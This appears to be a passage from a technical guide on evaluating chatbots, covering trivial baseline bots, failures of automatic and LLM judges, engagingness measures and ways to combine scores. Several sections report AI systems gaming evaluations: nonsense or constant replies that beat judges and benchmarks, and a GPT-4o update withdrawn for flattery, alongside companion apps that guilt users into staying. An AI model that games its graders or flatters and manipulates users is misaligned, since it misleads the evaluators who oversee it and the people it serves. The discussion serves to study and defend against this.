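| Constant | One fixed sentence, such as "Hello" | The metric rewards fluent text in any context |
| Empty | "I don't know" to questions, "ok" to statements | The metric rewards having nothing to contradict |
| Copying | The other speaker's last message | The metric rewards shared words |
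| Restating | A sentence from its persona | The metric rewards persona facts in any context |
| Mismatched | Real replies from a chatbot with a different persona | The metric rewards detail, whether or not it fits |

The test includes the mismatched bot, whose replies aren't bland, because a metric can give "I don't know" a low score for the wrong reason. A simple word count would score that reply low because it is short, but word count doesn't measure consistency.

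The evaluator has to test the empty bots with the same contexts, number of turns, judge, prompt and filters as the real systems. The evaluator also needs scores for at least one chatbot that people like talking to, and for replies written by people. Comparing against the human score helps the evaluator recognize when a score is too high to indicate good conversation, as with the restating bot's C score.

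Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, give a rule for deciding whether a metric has passed. It can serve as a headline result only if

f(a₀) + ε ≤ f(a_ref), with ε > 0,

where f is the metric, a₀ is an agent that does nothing and a_ref is a working reference agent. A tie therefore counts as a failure. They leave the size of ε open. Two standard errors of the difference between the two scores would be a reasonable minimum, since a smaller gap could be noise. For chatbots, the same condition should hold for each of the five bots.

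A metric that fails this test can still be useful. Contradict@1 counts contradictions correctly, and an evaluator may well want that count. But it can't be the main evidence that one chatbot is better than another unless it is paired with a second metric on which the same empty bot does badly. Hardly any of the consistency metrics compared earlier could be the main evidence on its own, because the restating bot would match or beat a good chatbot on nearly all of them.

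Grynets and colleagues at the software company EPAM adopted the rule after their own metrics misled them. They were testing an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, and one metric compared the printed output of the original and the translation. Two empty outputs have a similarity of 1.0, and the Oracle original printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 pieces of code. An empty translation beat the real agent on every headline metric they had published up to then. Scoring a chatbot's line as consistent because it contains nothing to check is the same mistake.

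This kind of check is becoming common for benchmarks of AI agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In some of these tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. Refusing leaves the customer database unchanged, just as ignoring the customer would. The documentation for the benchmark *MultiVerse* (2026) includes the same kind of check, in which an agent that gives one fixed, uninformative reply passes 0 of 397 tasks.

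Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, show why the test also needs the mismatched bot. They audited the scorer of a benchmark in which agents collect trade records. An empty file with tidy accompanying information scored 0.648 out of 1. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records. Testing only the empty file would not have revealed that the scorer did not check whether the records were true.

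*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to summarise a chapter but submitted nothing and got a perfect score, even though the benchmark's own validity check had marked the submission invalid. The recommended fix is to make scoring depend on that check. A consistency metric could similarly record "nothing to judge" for an empty reply instead of a 1, and report how often this happened.

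### GenericBot

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) used a trivial bot, *GenericBot*, to test a rating scheme for Google's chatbot Meena. GenericBot answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They compared it with DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft, on 1,477 contexts of one to three turns, and five crowdworkers rated each reply.

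The workers first judged whether a reply was *sensible*, meaning completely reasonable in context. They were told to reject anything confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If a reply was sensible, they then judged whether it was *specific*. "That's nice" in answer to "I love tennis" is sensible but not specific, while a reply about Roger Federer is both.

| Chatbot | Sensible | Specific | Average of the two |
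|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

GenericBot scores 8 points higher on sensibleness alone. With 1,477 contexts, this difference is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Sensibleness included consistency. In one context, a speaker who has just said they like films, mostly science fiction, has to name a favourite. "I don't like movies" would count as not sensible because it contradicts what they just said. GenericBot's lead is therefore partly an example of a consistency rating that favours a bland chatbot. The ratings don't separate contradictions from other kinds of nonsense, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from consistency.

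The setup probably helped GenericBot too, because workers judged one reply at a time and never saw the repetition. The bot still failed on 30% of the contexts, presumably ones like "How are you?", where "I don't know" is an odd answer.

By the rule above, sensibleness fails as a headline metric, while specificity and the average both pass. The average passes partly because GenericBot's replies don't always make sense. An empty bot that was always sensible but never specific would average 50%, only one point below DialoGPT, though its harmonic mean would be 0%. Specificity, which GenericBot scores poorly on, is also a less reliable rating than sensibleness, since workers agreed with each other 66% of the time on specificity and 76% on sensibleness.

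Human scores are a useful reference because people don't reach 100% either. Adiwardana and colleagues found that 97% of human replies were sensible, and that the average of people's sensibleness and specificity scores was 86% in free conversation. If both figures describe the same conversations, about 75% of the human replies were specific, so a chatbot that was specific in every reply would not be talking like a person.

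### A nonsense phrase that beat 23 teams

Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, describe a competition for chatbots based on PersonaChat. One of its automatic metrics was *F1*, which compares the words in a chatbot's reply with those in the reply that the human speaker actually gave. Precision is the share of the chatbot's words that appear in the human reply, and recall is the share of the human's words that appear in the chatbot's reply. F1 combines them:

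F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

During the competition, the organisers found that a bot could get a higher F1 than any of the 23 teams by always replying "i am you to do and your is like". They built the phrase from frequent words in the training data. The bot scored 19.6 out of 100 on the test set, against 19.5 for the best entrant, Hugging Face. On the validation set the gap was larger, at 20.5 to 19.1. Lost in Conversation, the team that later won the human evaluation, had an F1 of 17.8.

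For example, one speaker in the dataset asks, "Do you watch Game of Thrones?" and the other answers, "No, I do not have much time for TV." The nonsense phrase and the human answer each have nine words and share two of them, "i" and "do". Precision and recall are therefore both 2/9, and F1 is 0.22, or 22 out of 100. "Never, but my sister is obsessed with it" would be a good answer, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the human one.

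It is possible to work out which words are worth including. If m words match and the two replies have n words in total, F1 equals 2m/n. Adding a word that has a probability p of matching raises the score, on average, when

(m + p)/(n + 1) > m/n,

which simplifies to p > m/n, or half the current F1. With an F1 of about 0.2, any word with more than a 10% chance of appearing in the human reply is worth adding. "I" and "you" clear that bar in almost any conversation, while "Thrones" clears it in very few. Early chatbots drifted towards "I don't know" for a similar reason.

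F1 measures word overlap rather than consistency, so the result doesn't show that any consistency metric is faulty. It does show that a widely used metric can give nonsense a higher score than every serious system, and that nobody will discover this without testing the metric on nonsense.

The organisers also tested for copying. Another metric, *Hits@1*, measured how often a model picked the real next reply from 20 candidates, the other 19 being drawn at random from the dataset. The organisers repeated the test with the partner's last message added as a candidate. People very rarely repeat what they have just heard, so the scores should hardly have changed. But most of the models did worse, and even Hugging Face's, which was affected least, lost some accuracy. The models had probably been relying on shared words, which the original test didn't reveal because the partner's message wasn't among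 the candidates.

The same addition would improve the ranking test of Welleck and colleagues. If, besides the 31 candidates, the test included "I don't know", the partner's last message and a sentence copied from the persona, an evaluator could count how often a model chose each of these three.

### Whether automatic judges notice dull replies

GenericBot's low score for specificity came from human raters, and an automatic judge might miss what they noticed. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models as Automatic Dialogue Evaluators*, using models that newer ones have since replaced. In 2,811 cases, they replaced a human reply with a generic one or with something the speaker had said earlier. They counted a replacement as detected if the judge's score fell by more than a set threshold. When asked about interestingness,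 Google's PaLM 2 detected 43% of the replacements and ChatGPT detected 11%. For specificity, the figures were 41% and 26%.

The researchers also had ChatGPT rewrite 40 good conversations, five times each, so that the chatbot in them gave only generic replies. The judges then scored the originals and the rewrites for engagingness.

| Judge | Correlation with reference ratings of engagingness | Generic versions detected |
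|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.71 | 15% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Chimera-13B | 0.67 | 9% |
| Tulu-13B | 0.66 | 11% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | 0.61 | 62% |
| WizardLM-13B | 0.58 | 5% |
| Baize-13B | 0.54 | 0% |

The reference ratings came partly from people and partly from GPT-4. ChatGPT agreed with them best but detected only 15% of the generic conversations. LLaMA-2-Chat detected four times as many, although it agreed less with the reference ratings. This comparison is rough because ChatGPT gave scores out of five, while the researchers scored the open models by the probability of the answer "Yes", so the same threshold may have been stricter for one kind of score than the other. Still, only one of the seven judges detected at least a third of the generic conversations.

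More recent judges have done much better on single replies. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics* (2024), Vasselli and Watanabe took 100 everyday conversations and replaced the next human reply with a fixed phrase or a copy of the previous message. They counted how often each metric scored the replacement at least as high as the human reply. DialogRPT and UniEval in the table are smaller models trained to rate text. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order.

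| Metric | Agreement with human ratings (Kendall's τ) | "I don't know" | "I don't know, what do you think?" | Copy of the last message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | 0.02 | 15% | 43% | 19% |
| UniEval | 0.35 | 2% | 14% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 1% | 18% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 0.55 | 2% | 3% | 1% |

These replies almost never succeeded with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) reports success rates of 2%, 4% and 1% for GPT-4o. Adding "what do you think?" made the empty reply more successful with every metric in the table, so a test should include both a plain empty bot and one that asks questions.

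These results don't guarantee that a consistency judge built on a similar model would do equally well. The GPT judges were instructed to give the lowest mark for content to replies that were "generic or boring", but prompts for judging persona consistency usually include no such instruction. The comparison was also easy because the alternative was always a real human reply. Each test covered a single reply, not a whole conversation.

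Judges also differ widely when the task has a correct answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges compare replies to reasoning problems with a reference solution. Each reply was just a punctuation mark or an opening phrase, with no solution. On one dataset, LLaMA3-70B accepted 66% of them on average, GPT-4o accepted 10% and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that one judge will reject empty replies because another did.

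None of these studies tested a judge of persona consistency on empty replies. Until someone tests a particular judge and prompt this way, we can only guess how they would score "I don't know."

### Why correlation with human ratings is not enough

Researchers usually validate a dialogue metric by checking how well its scores correlate with human ratings. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes the correlations of the newer metrics as moderate and heavily dependent on the dataset. But even a high correlation would not show that a metric gives trivial bots low scores.

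One reason is that the sample may contain hardly any trivial replies. Suppose a metric and human raters both score replies from 1 to 5, and their scores for ordinary replies each have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and correlate at 0.60. Suppose also that the metric gives every copied message a 5, while people give it a 1. If 1% of the replies in the sample are copies, the correlation falls only to 0.54, which most readers would still consider respectable. Yet the metric would give a perfect score to a bot that only copied messages.

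The other reason is that a metric can learn to reward something that merely accompanies quality. Vasselli and Watanabe suggest that this is why copied messages can score well. Developers often train a relevance metric to tell real replies from random ones taken from other conversations. Real replies tend to share more words with the previous message than random ones do, so the metric learns to reward overlap. This works well for ordinary replies, but a copy of the previous message has the greatest overlap possible. In their results, UniEval and GPT-3.5 agreed with human ratings far better than DialogRPT did, yet they scored copies too highly about three times as often.

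An older metric called ADEM failed in a similar way. Its developers had trained it to predict human ratings from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated significantly with those ratings. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) ran it on Twitter conversations whose replies each had an average human rating of at least 4. ADEM gave these replies an average of 2.75, compared with 3.03 for replies that repeated the context and 3.18 when every reply was "fantastic! how are you?" Reversing the word order of the human replies left the average at 2.75. Most of ADEM's scores fell in a narrow band around 2.75, so it could hardly distinguish good replies from bad ones.

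Correlation with human votes doesn't protect a benchmark from deliberate cheating either. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested constant replies on AlpacaEval 2.0, whose rankings correlate highly with human votes. Plain constant replies won less than 1% of comparisons, but a specially constructed one reached a win rate of 86.5%. Simple bots can therefore reveal that a metric is weak, but a metric that gives them low scores may still be vulnerable to a system designed or trained to exploit it.

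The form of the score also matters. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe used GPT-4o as a judge in two ways, either taking the whole number from 1 to 5 that it gave or averaging the five possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gave each. Whole-number scoring agreed slightly better with human ratings (0.56 against 0.53), but on everyday conversations it let through 10% of the trick replies, compared with 3% for weighted scoring. Many of the failures were ties. A yes-or-no consistency judge has only two possible scores for each line, so ties between a good reply and an empty one are likely to be even more common.

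An evaluator should also repeat the test whenever the judge model changes. In the 2025 study, one version of GPT-3.5 scored a copied message at least as high as the human reply 60% of the time, and a later version did so 41% of the time. Both versions had the same product name, so readers cannot tell which result applies if a paper's judge is listed only as "GPT-3.5".

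## Measuring engagingness so that dullness shows

A bland chatbot can pass most consistency tests, so an evaluation also needs a measure of engagingness that gives bland replies low scores. Evaluators have six main options.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after a live conversation | Repetition, and whether the rater enjoyed talking | Small differences between chatbots |
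| Side-by-side preference | Small differences between chatbots | How good either one is, since both may be dull |
| Rating of single replies | Replies that are dull on their own | Repetition over several turns |
| Word statistics | Common or repeated words | Whether the words make sense |
| LLM judge | Whatever the prompt describes, at low cost | Some of what people enjoy |
| Behaviour of real users | Whether people stay and come back | Why they do |

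### Single replies and whole conversations

Raters who see one reply at a time miss repetition and can miss a gradual loss of interest. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, used a negotiation exercise in which a learner talks to a scripted character over 23 exchanges. They had a small Llama 3 model write an alternative to each of the character's lines, and 38 people rated how interesting both versions were on a scale from 1 to 3. The average ratings did not differ significantly, but the model's lines lost 0.018 points per turn relative to the scripted ones, or about 0.4 points by the end, on a scale only two points wide. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed this decline. Of the qualities rated, interest correlated most strongly with overall quality, at 0.66.

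Whole conversations are harder to compare than single replies because each rater has a different one. *ComperDial* (Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by giving 97 chatbots the same 15 human-written conversations. Each chatbot supplied one speaker's line at every turn, and raters scored each of the seven lines separately, then all seven together. Raters agreed slightly more on whole conversations (0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance) than on single lines (0.56).

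The drawback is that the other speaker's lines never change. If a chatbot answers "I don't know", the partner's next line still responds to the livelier line that a person originally wrote. Raters can see that the reply is dull, but not that it would have stalled the conversation.

### Which features make a chatbot engaging

See and colleagues had each of 28 configurations of a PersonaChat model hold live, six-turn conversations with more than 100 crowdworkers. The workers then answered eight questions, about engagingness, interestingness, inquisitiveness, listening, repetition, fluency, making sense and humanness. The engagingness question was "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?", with four answers from "not at all" to "a lot". Workers also guessed which of two personas the chatbot had. The scores below include the researchers' adjustment for harsh and lenient workers.

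*What makes a good conversation? How controllable attributes affect human judgments* varied four features of a chatbot's replies: repetition, specificity, relatedness to the partner's last message, and how often the chatbot asked a question. One method trained the model with a label for the desired level of a feature. The other, *weighted decoding*, changed the probability of each word as the model wrote. For example, a positive weight on rare words made them more likely.

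Repetition mattered most. In the original model's replies, 47% of word pairs had already appeared in one of its earlier replies, compared with 5% for people. Cutting that share below 1% raised the engagingness score from 2.29 to 2.82, while people scored 3.04. The score for making sense rose less than half as much, from 3.35 to 3.58. Most repeated replies make sense, so asking whether a reply makes sense is a poor way to detect repetition.

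### Specificity

See and colleagues measured specificity by how rare a reply's words are. If a dataset has R replies and c of them contain the word w, the *inverse document frequency* of w is

IDF(w) = log(R / c).

They rescaled it so that the most common word scores 0 and the rarest scores 1:

NIDF(w) = (IDF(w) − lowest IDF) / (highest IDF − lowest IDF).

The specificity of a reply is the average NIDF of its words.

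Suppose a dataset has 2,000 replies, and the most common word, "i", appears in 1,000 of them and the rarest words in one. With base-10 logarithms, the formula becomes log(1,000 / c) / 3, where c is the number of replies that contain the word. A word that appears in 100 replies scores 0.33, and one that appears in 10 scores 0.67. If "don't" and "know" each appear in 100 replies, "I don't know" scores (0 + 0.33 + 0.33) / 3 = 0.22. If "made" appears in 100, "lentil" in one and "curry" in 10, "I made lentil curry" scores (0 + 0.33 + 1 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.50.

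The next table gives the results for weighted decoding. All the chatbots in it have the repetition control, and the one with a weight of 0 has no other control.

| Weight on rare words | Average NIDF | Engagingness | Interestingness | Fluency | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 2.41 | 2.35 | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.53 | 3.58 |
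| 4 | 0.21 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.45 | 3.54 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 2.87 |
| People | 0.21 | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.68 |

The lowest and highest weights both did badly. The most engaging setting, a weight of 4, used rare words about as often as people do, but its replies were slightly less fluent and made slightly less sense. Each score has an uncertainty of roughly 0.12, so the step from 0 to 4 is by itself weak evidence of either the gain in engagingness or the losses in fluency and sense. The losses continued at a weight of 6, and by 8 they were far too large to be noise.

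On the four-point scale, weights of 4 and 6 improved interestingness by only about 0.1. See and colleagues had expected a bigger effect, so they also ran side-by-side tests in which workers read two finished conversations and chose the more interesting speaker, with about 300 usable judgements per comparison. The chatbot with a weight of 6 beat the one with a weight of 0 in 84.1% of comparisons, and the chatbot with a weight of 4 won 75.5%. A chatbot trained to be about as specific as the one with a weight of 4 won 56.2%.

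Side-by-side tests can clearly show differences that are hard to see in separate ratings. See and colleagues also suspect that workers in the live study were partly rating the task, since getting to know a stranger from a list of five facts is of limited interest. The tasks also differed. Readers in the side-by-side test only had to pick the more interesting speaker, so they didn't need to penalise an odd sentence and never had to reply to it. This may be why a weight of 6 did so well side by side, even though it was no more engaging than a weight of 4 in live conversation.

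Paid raters may also rate dull replies too generously. After looking at 100 examples themselves, the researchers picked a setting that made the chatbot less likely to ignore its partner, but crowdworkers rated that chatbot a slightly worse listener. The researchers hypothesized that, compared with themselves, crowdworkers mind generic, unrelated replies less and slightly nonsensical ones more. In a later blog post, See suspected that people paid to chat are neither very engaging nor good judges of whether a conversation is engaging, and suggested that people who chat for fun might be better.

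### Asking questions

A chatbot can also become more engaging by asking about the other person. See and colleagues trained a model to ask questions at different rates.

| Replies containing a question | Engagingness | Listening | Persona picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.84 | 3.10 | 86% |
| 17% | 2.88 | 3.14 | 85% |
| 49% | 2.88 | 3.24 | 84% |
| 66% | 2.99 | 3.11 | 80% |
| 80% | 2.87 | 2.94 | 79% |
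| 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 | 72% |

The chatbot rated most engaging asked a question in 65.7% of its replies, more than twice the rate in the human conversations (28.8%). But the differences between the chatbots' engagingness scores are small compared with the uncertainty, and people scored higher than any of these chatbots while asking questions much less often.

The last row is a warning for anyone who wants to combine engagingness with consistency. That chatbot asked a question in almost every reply, yet only 11.9% of workers said that it asked too many. Its engagingness was just 0.08 below that of the same model without question control. A chatbot that only asked questions would be as free of contradictions as the empty bot, and it might still get an ordinary engagingness score. (The real one often made a comment as well.)

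The last column can be used to detect this, because workers found it harder to recognise the persona as the number of questions increased. The task probably also made them more patient with questions, since they had been instructed to get to know each other. See and colleagues note that people may be less tolerant of constant questions in ordinary life.

### How rare words fool the formulas

Researchers often report diversity instead of specificity. The usual measure is *distinct-n*:

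distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences.

Another is entropy, applied here to words instead of trait labels:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

where p(w) is the share of the output that consists of the word w. Here a higher value counts as better.

Suppose three chatbots answer the question about dinner, and the word counts are the same as before. Of the words in the third reply, "again" appears in 100 replies in the dataset, "Portugal" in 10, and each of the others in one.

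| Reply | Average NIDF | Distinct-1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| "I made lentil curry" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| "Walrus tariffs baffled Portugal again" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.32 |

The nonsense reply scores highest on NIDF and entropy and ties on distinct-1. None of the formulas includes the question, so they cannot penalise a reply for failing to answer it. For a single reply with no repeated words, distinct-1 is always 1 and entropy depends only on the number of words.

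The two diversity measures behave differently over several turns. If the first chatbot says "I don't know" three times, it has used three different words out of nine, and its distinct-1 falls to 0.33. Its entropy stays at 1.58, because each word still makes up a third of the output. Distinct-n is therefore better at detecting exact repetition. But it falls as a conversation gets longer, because any speaker reuses words, so a fair comparison needs the same number of words from each chatbot.

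Real models produce this kind of nonsense when developers optimize too strongly for a formula's score. In one example from See and colleagues, the ordinary model replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" to someone who mentioned studying law. That reply has an average NIDF of 0.17. With a weight of 10 on rare words, the model replied with gibberish in several languages, which scored 0.72.

Adding a formula for relevance doesn't fully solve the problem. When See and colleagues heavily weighted words related to the partner's message, the model answered a question about getting coffee with a list of drinks. The list's similarity to the question was 0.72, while the ordinary model's good answer scored −0.02. As with the C score, a result well above the human level is a warning sign.

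### LLM judges of engagingness

Unlike these formulas, an LLM judge can recognise when a reply doesn't answer the question. Its prompt can also define engagingness. *MEEP* (Ferron, Shore and colleagues, 2023) divides it into five parts: varied replies, encouraging the other person to respond, interestingness, fit with the context, and making the other person feel included. The criteria for variety and fit with the context directly target bland replies. In *PingPong* (2024), a benchmark for role-playing models, a judge quotes from the conversation before scoring entertainment value and character consistency.

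A judge that scores consistency and engagingness separately can still base both scores on the same impression. *TRACE Bench* (2026) warns that judges of role-play may confuse fluency, length, theatricality and faithfulness to the persona. An evaluator can test for this by giving the judge a charming reply that contradicts the persona and a dull one that agrees with it. If the two scores rise and fall together, the judge is not measuring two separate qualities.

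Studies of how well LLM judges agree with people have produced very different results. Probably the most relevant is *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), which compared five LLMs' ratings with reports from people who had interacted with a robot. Correlations for enjoyment ranged from 0.46 to 0.72, and more capable models did better. The LLMs' ratings varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.72 against 1.12, so they may understate the gap between a dull conversation and a lively one.

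Other studies found both stronger and weaker agreement between LLM and human ratings. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between the two for dialogue. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was the best judge, but its correlations with human ratings were only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style.

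Small models did worse still in a 2025 competition to predict human ratings of whole conversations. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) reports average correlations of 0.14 to 0.17 over ten qualities, including curiosity and avoiding repetition. These averages use absolute values, so ranking conversations backwards counted as much as ranking them correctly. With the signs restored, the organisers' judge averages 0.12 and the team's own prompted judge 0.06. The correlations were low partly because each conversation had only one human rater and the rating scales changed between the training and test data.

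A judge's good average agreement with people can also hide poor agreement on the cases that matter most. Lu and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the overall quality of lines from their negotiation exercise. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.63 for scripted lines and 0.00 for model-written lines. Showing the judge six examples with human ratings raised the correlation for model-written lines to about 0.66. Evaluators comparing chatbots should therefore check the judge on chatbot replies, not human ones. A second LLM judge cannot replace this check. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of memory in AI companions, notes that agreement between judges does not establish that companion users would agree with them.

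LLM judges may also undervalue what makes a reply engaging. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six judges with human votes on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous replies. All six gave creative and engaging writing less credit than people did. Their prompts didn't ask them to value creativity, so a better prompt might help. The data covered only single replies, so the study doesn't show how the judges would score a chatbot that becomes tedious by the tenth turn.

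### Length bias

Maia Polo and colleagues also found that the judges favoured shorter replies than people did. Recent studies have produced conflicting results on whether LLM judges favour long answers, as they are often thought to.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of ordinary chatbot answers. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Its bias score is positive when a judge prefers the longer answer. The score was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. The Llama and Gemini models had shown almost no length bias in the tests by Norman and colleagues.

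The choice of pairs may explain the difference. Ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, whereas adding filler to an answer changes little else. Filler is also dull, so the test with expanded answers is more useful for engagingness. If people often prefer the longer of two answers because it contains more, a judge whose verdicts don't correlate with length is biased towards brevity compared with them.

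Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by comparing replies of similar length. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of news articles, and the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. That figure fell to 57% after the researchers had the models rewrite each summary to be close to a target length. The order of presentation then became the main problem. When the two summaries were swapped, one judge chose the same position, and so a different summary, in up to 53% of pairs. An evaluator should run every comparison in both orders and let the judge declare a tie.

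A strict length limit is less suitable for conversation, where a one-word reply like "Ribs!" may be the right answer. Evaluators can instead report the average length of each chatbot's replies and check whether the leading chatbot still leads when the replies being compared are of similar length.

### What real users do

Companies can observe whether people keep talking and come back, which avoids the artificial setting of paid raters. They can also tune a chatbot to improve those numbers, as Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) did on the companion app Chai in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They trained a model on users' behaviour to predict which replies would keep a conversation going, and had the chatbot choose the highest-scoring of several candidate replies. Average conversation length rose by up to 70%, and user retention rose by more than 30%.

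Gains in engagement may not come from better conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that when a user says goodbye, some companion apps try to make them feel guilty or hint at something they are about to miss. In experiments, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The paper attributes the effect to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment.

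Long conversations can also mean that the chatbot is slow to help. Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, simulated conversations between friends and couples, which could end once the speaker's need had been met. Conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted 9.9 turns on average and scored 3.87 out of 5 for satisfaction. Those with a version of GPT-3.5 that had instructions to act securely attached lasted 8.7 turns and scored 4.51. All ten chatbots in the comparison also scored higher on willingness to continue than on satisfaction. The speakers in these simulations were themselves language models, so this is only weak evidence about how people feel. (The study also has a score called "engagement", but that measures how willing the *chatbot* is to stay involved. A clingy chatbot could do well on it.)

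A few heavy users can also dominate an average. Suppose 100 people try a dull chatbot. Ninety give up after two messages, and ten lonely people send 100 each, so the average is 11.8 messages. If another 100 people try a better chatbot and each sends ten messages, the average is only 10. The medians are 2 and 10, which correctly rank the better chatbot higher.

Thumbs-up ratings measure enjoyment better than time spent chatting does, but a chatbot can get them through flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that this may have contributed to the problem. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model's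 behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

Flattery is a difficult case for any measure of engagingness because people may enjoy it. It is also often bland, since "What a brilliant idea!" fits almost any message. One way to detect it is to have different users present opposite opinions and count how often the chatbot praises both. The simplest check on time spent as a measure is to ask a random sample of users how much they enjoyed the conversation. The sample has to include those who left after two messages, because a survey at the end of long sessions would reach only the people who stayed.

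## Combining consistency and engagingness in one evaluation

When one chatbot is more consistent and another is more engaging, an evaluator has to decide how to weigh the two qualities. The table shows four ways to combine or compare the scores. In the formulas, c is the consistency score and e is the engagingness score. Both run from 0 to 1 and higher is better, so a contradiction rate of 4% becomes a consistency score of 0.96.

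| Method | Formula | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (c + e) / 2 | A gain on one score makes up for an equal loss on the other |
| Harmonic mean | 2ce / (c + e) | A chatbot that fails on either score is of little use |
| Minimum requirement | Rank by c, but only among chatbots with e ≥ m (or the reverse) | The chatbot is unusable below a known level |
| Two columns | A dominates B if A is better on one score and no worse on the other | Readers have different priorities, or the claim is that a new version is an improvement |

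### What the averages do with a lopsided chatbot

A plain average would rank a chatbot that gives empty replies, scoring 1 for consistency and 0 for engagingness, above one that scores 0.45 on both. Changing the weights doesn't solve this. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that under any weighted average, a system can rank above another despite being worse on the quality that matters most. The paper recommends setting a minimum for that quality and using a combined score to rank only the systems that meet it.

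The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score than the plain average is. It is at most twice the lower score, so it is 0 if either score is 0. For a consistency score c and an engagingness score e, it is (c − e)² / (2(c + e)) below the plain average, so the gap grows quickly as the scores move apart. GenericBot scored 70% for sensibleness and 0% for specificity, which gives a plain average of 35% but a harmonic mean of 0%. DialoGPT's harmonic mean is 48%, close to its plain average of 51%.

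The choice of average can change a ranking substantially. *How Private is Private?* (2026) compares methods of hiding faces from recognition software, using five scores for each. One method ranked first by the plain average of its scores but twelfth by their harmonic mean.

The geometric mean, √(ce) for a consistency score c and an engagingness score e, lies between the plain average and the harmonic mean. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, gives the example of scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Their plain average is 0.60, the same as for three scores of 0.60, but their geometric mean is 0.335. Their harmonic mean would be 0.13.

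Both of these means are zero whenever either score is zero, so a chatbot with 90% and 0% ties with one that has 10% and 0%. Some benchmarks replace a zero with a small number, but the size of that number affects the result. *WebCompass* (2026), a test of web coding, uses one point. On a 100-point scale, this would raise GenericBot's harmonic mean from 0% to 2%. On a five-point scale, where one point is 20% of the maximum, it would raise the mean to 31%.

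According to *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), neither the plain average nor the geometric mean is inherently better, but a large gap between them reveals a weak score that the plain average hides. Calculating both is therefore an easy way to check for imbalance.

### PICon

Kim and colleagues use the harmonic mean in *PICon* to stop evasive chatbots from getting high consistency scores. They ask linked follow-up questions, check the answers against outside facts, and ask again later. The logic of this method comes from a declassified CIA report on Hungarian secret police interrogations.

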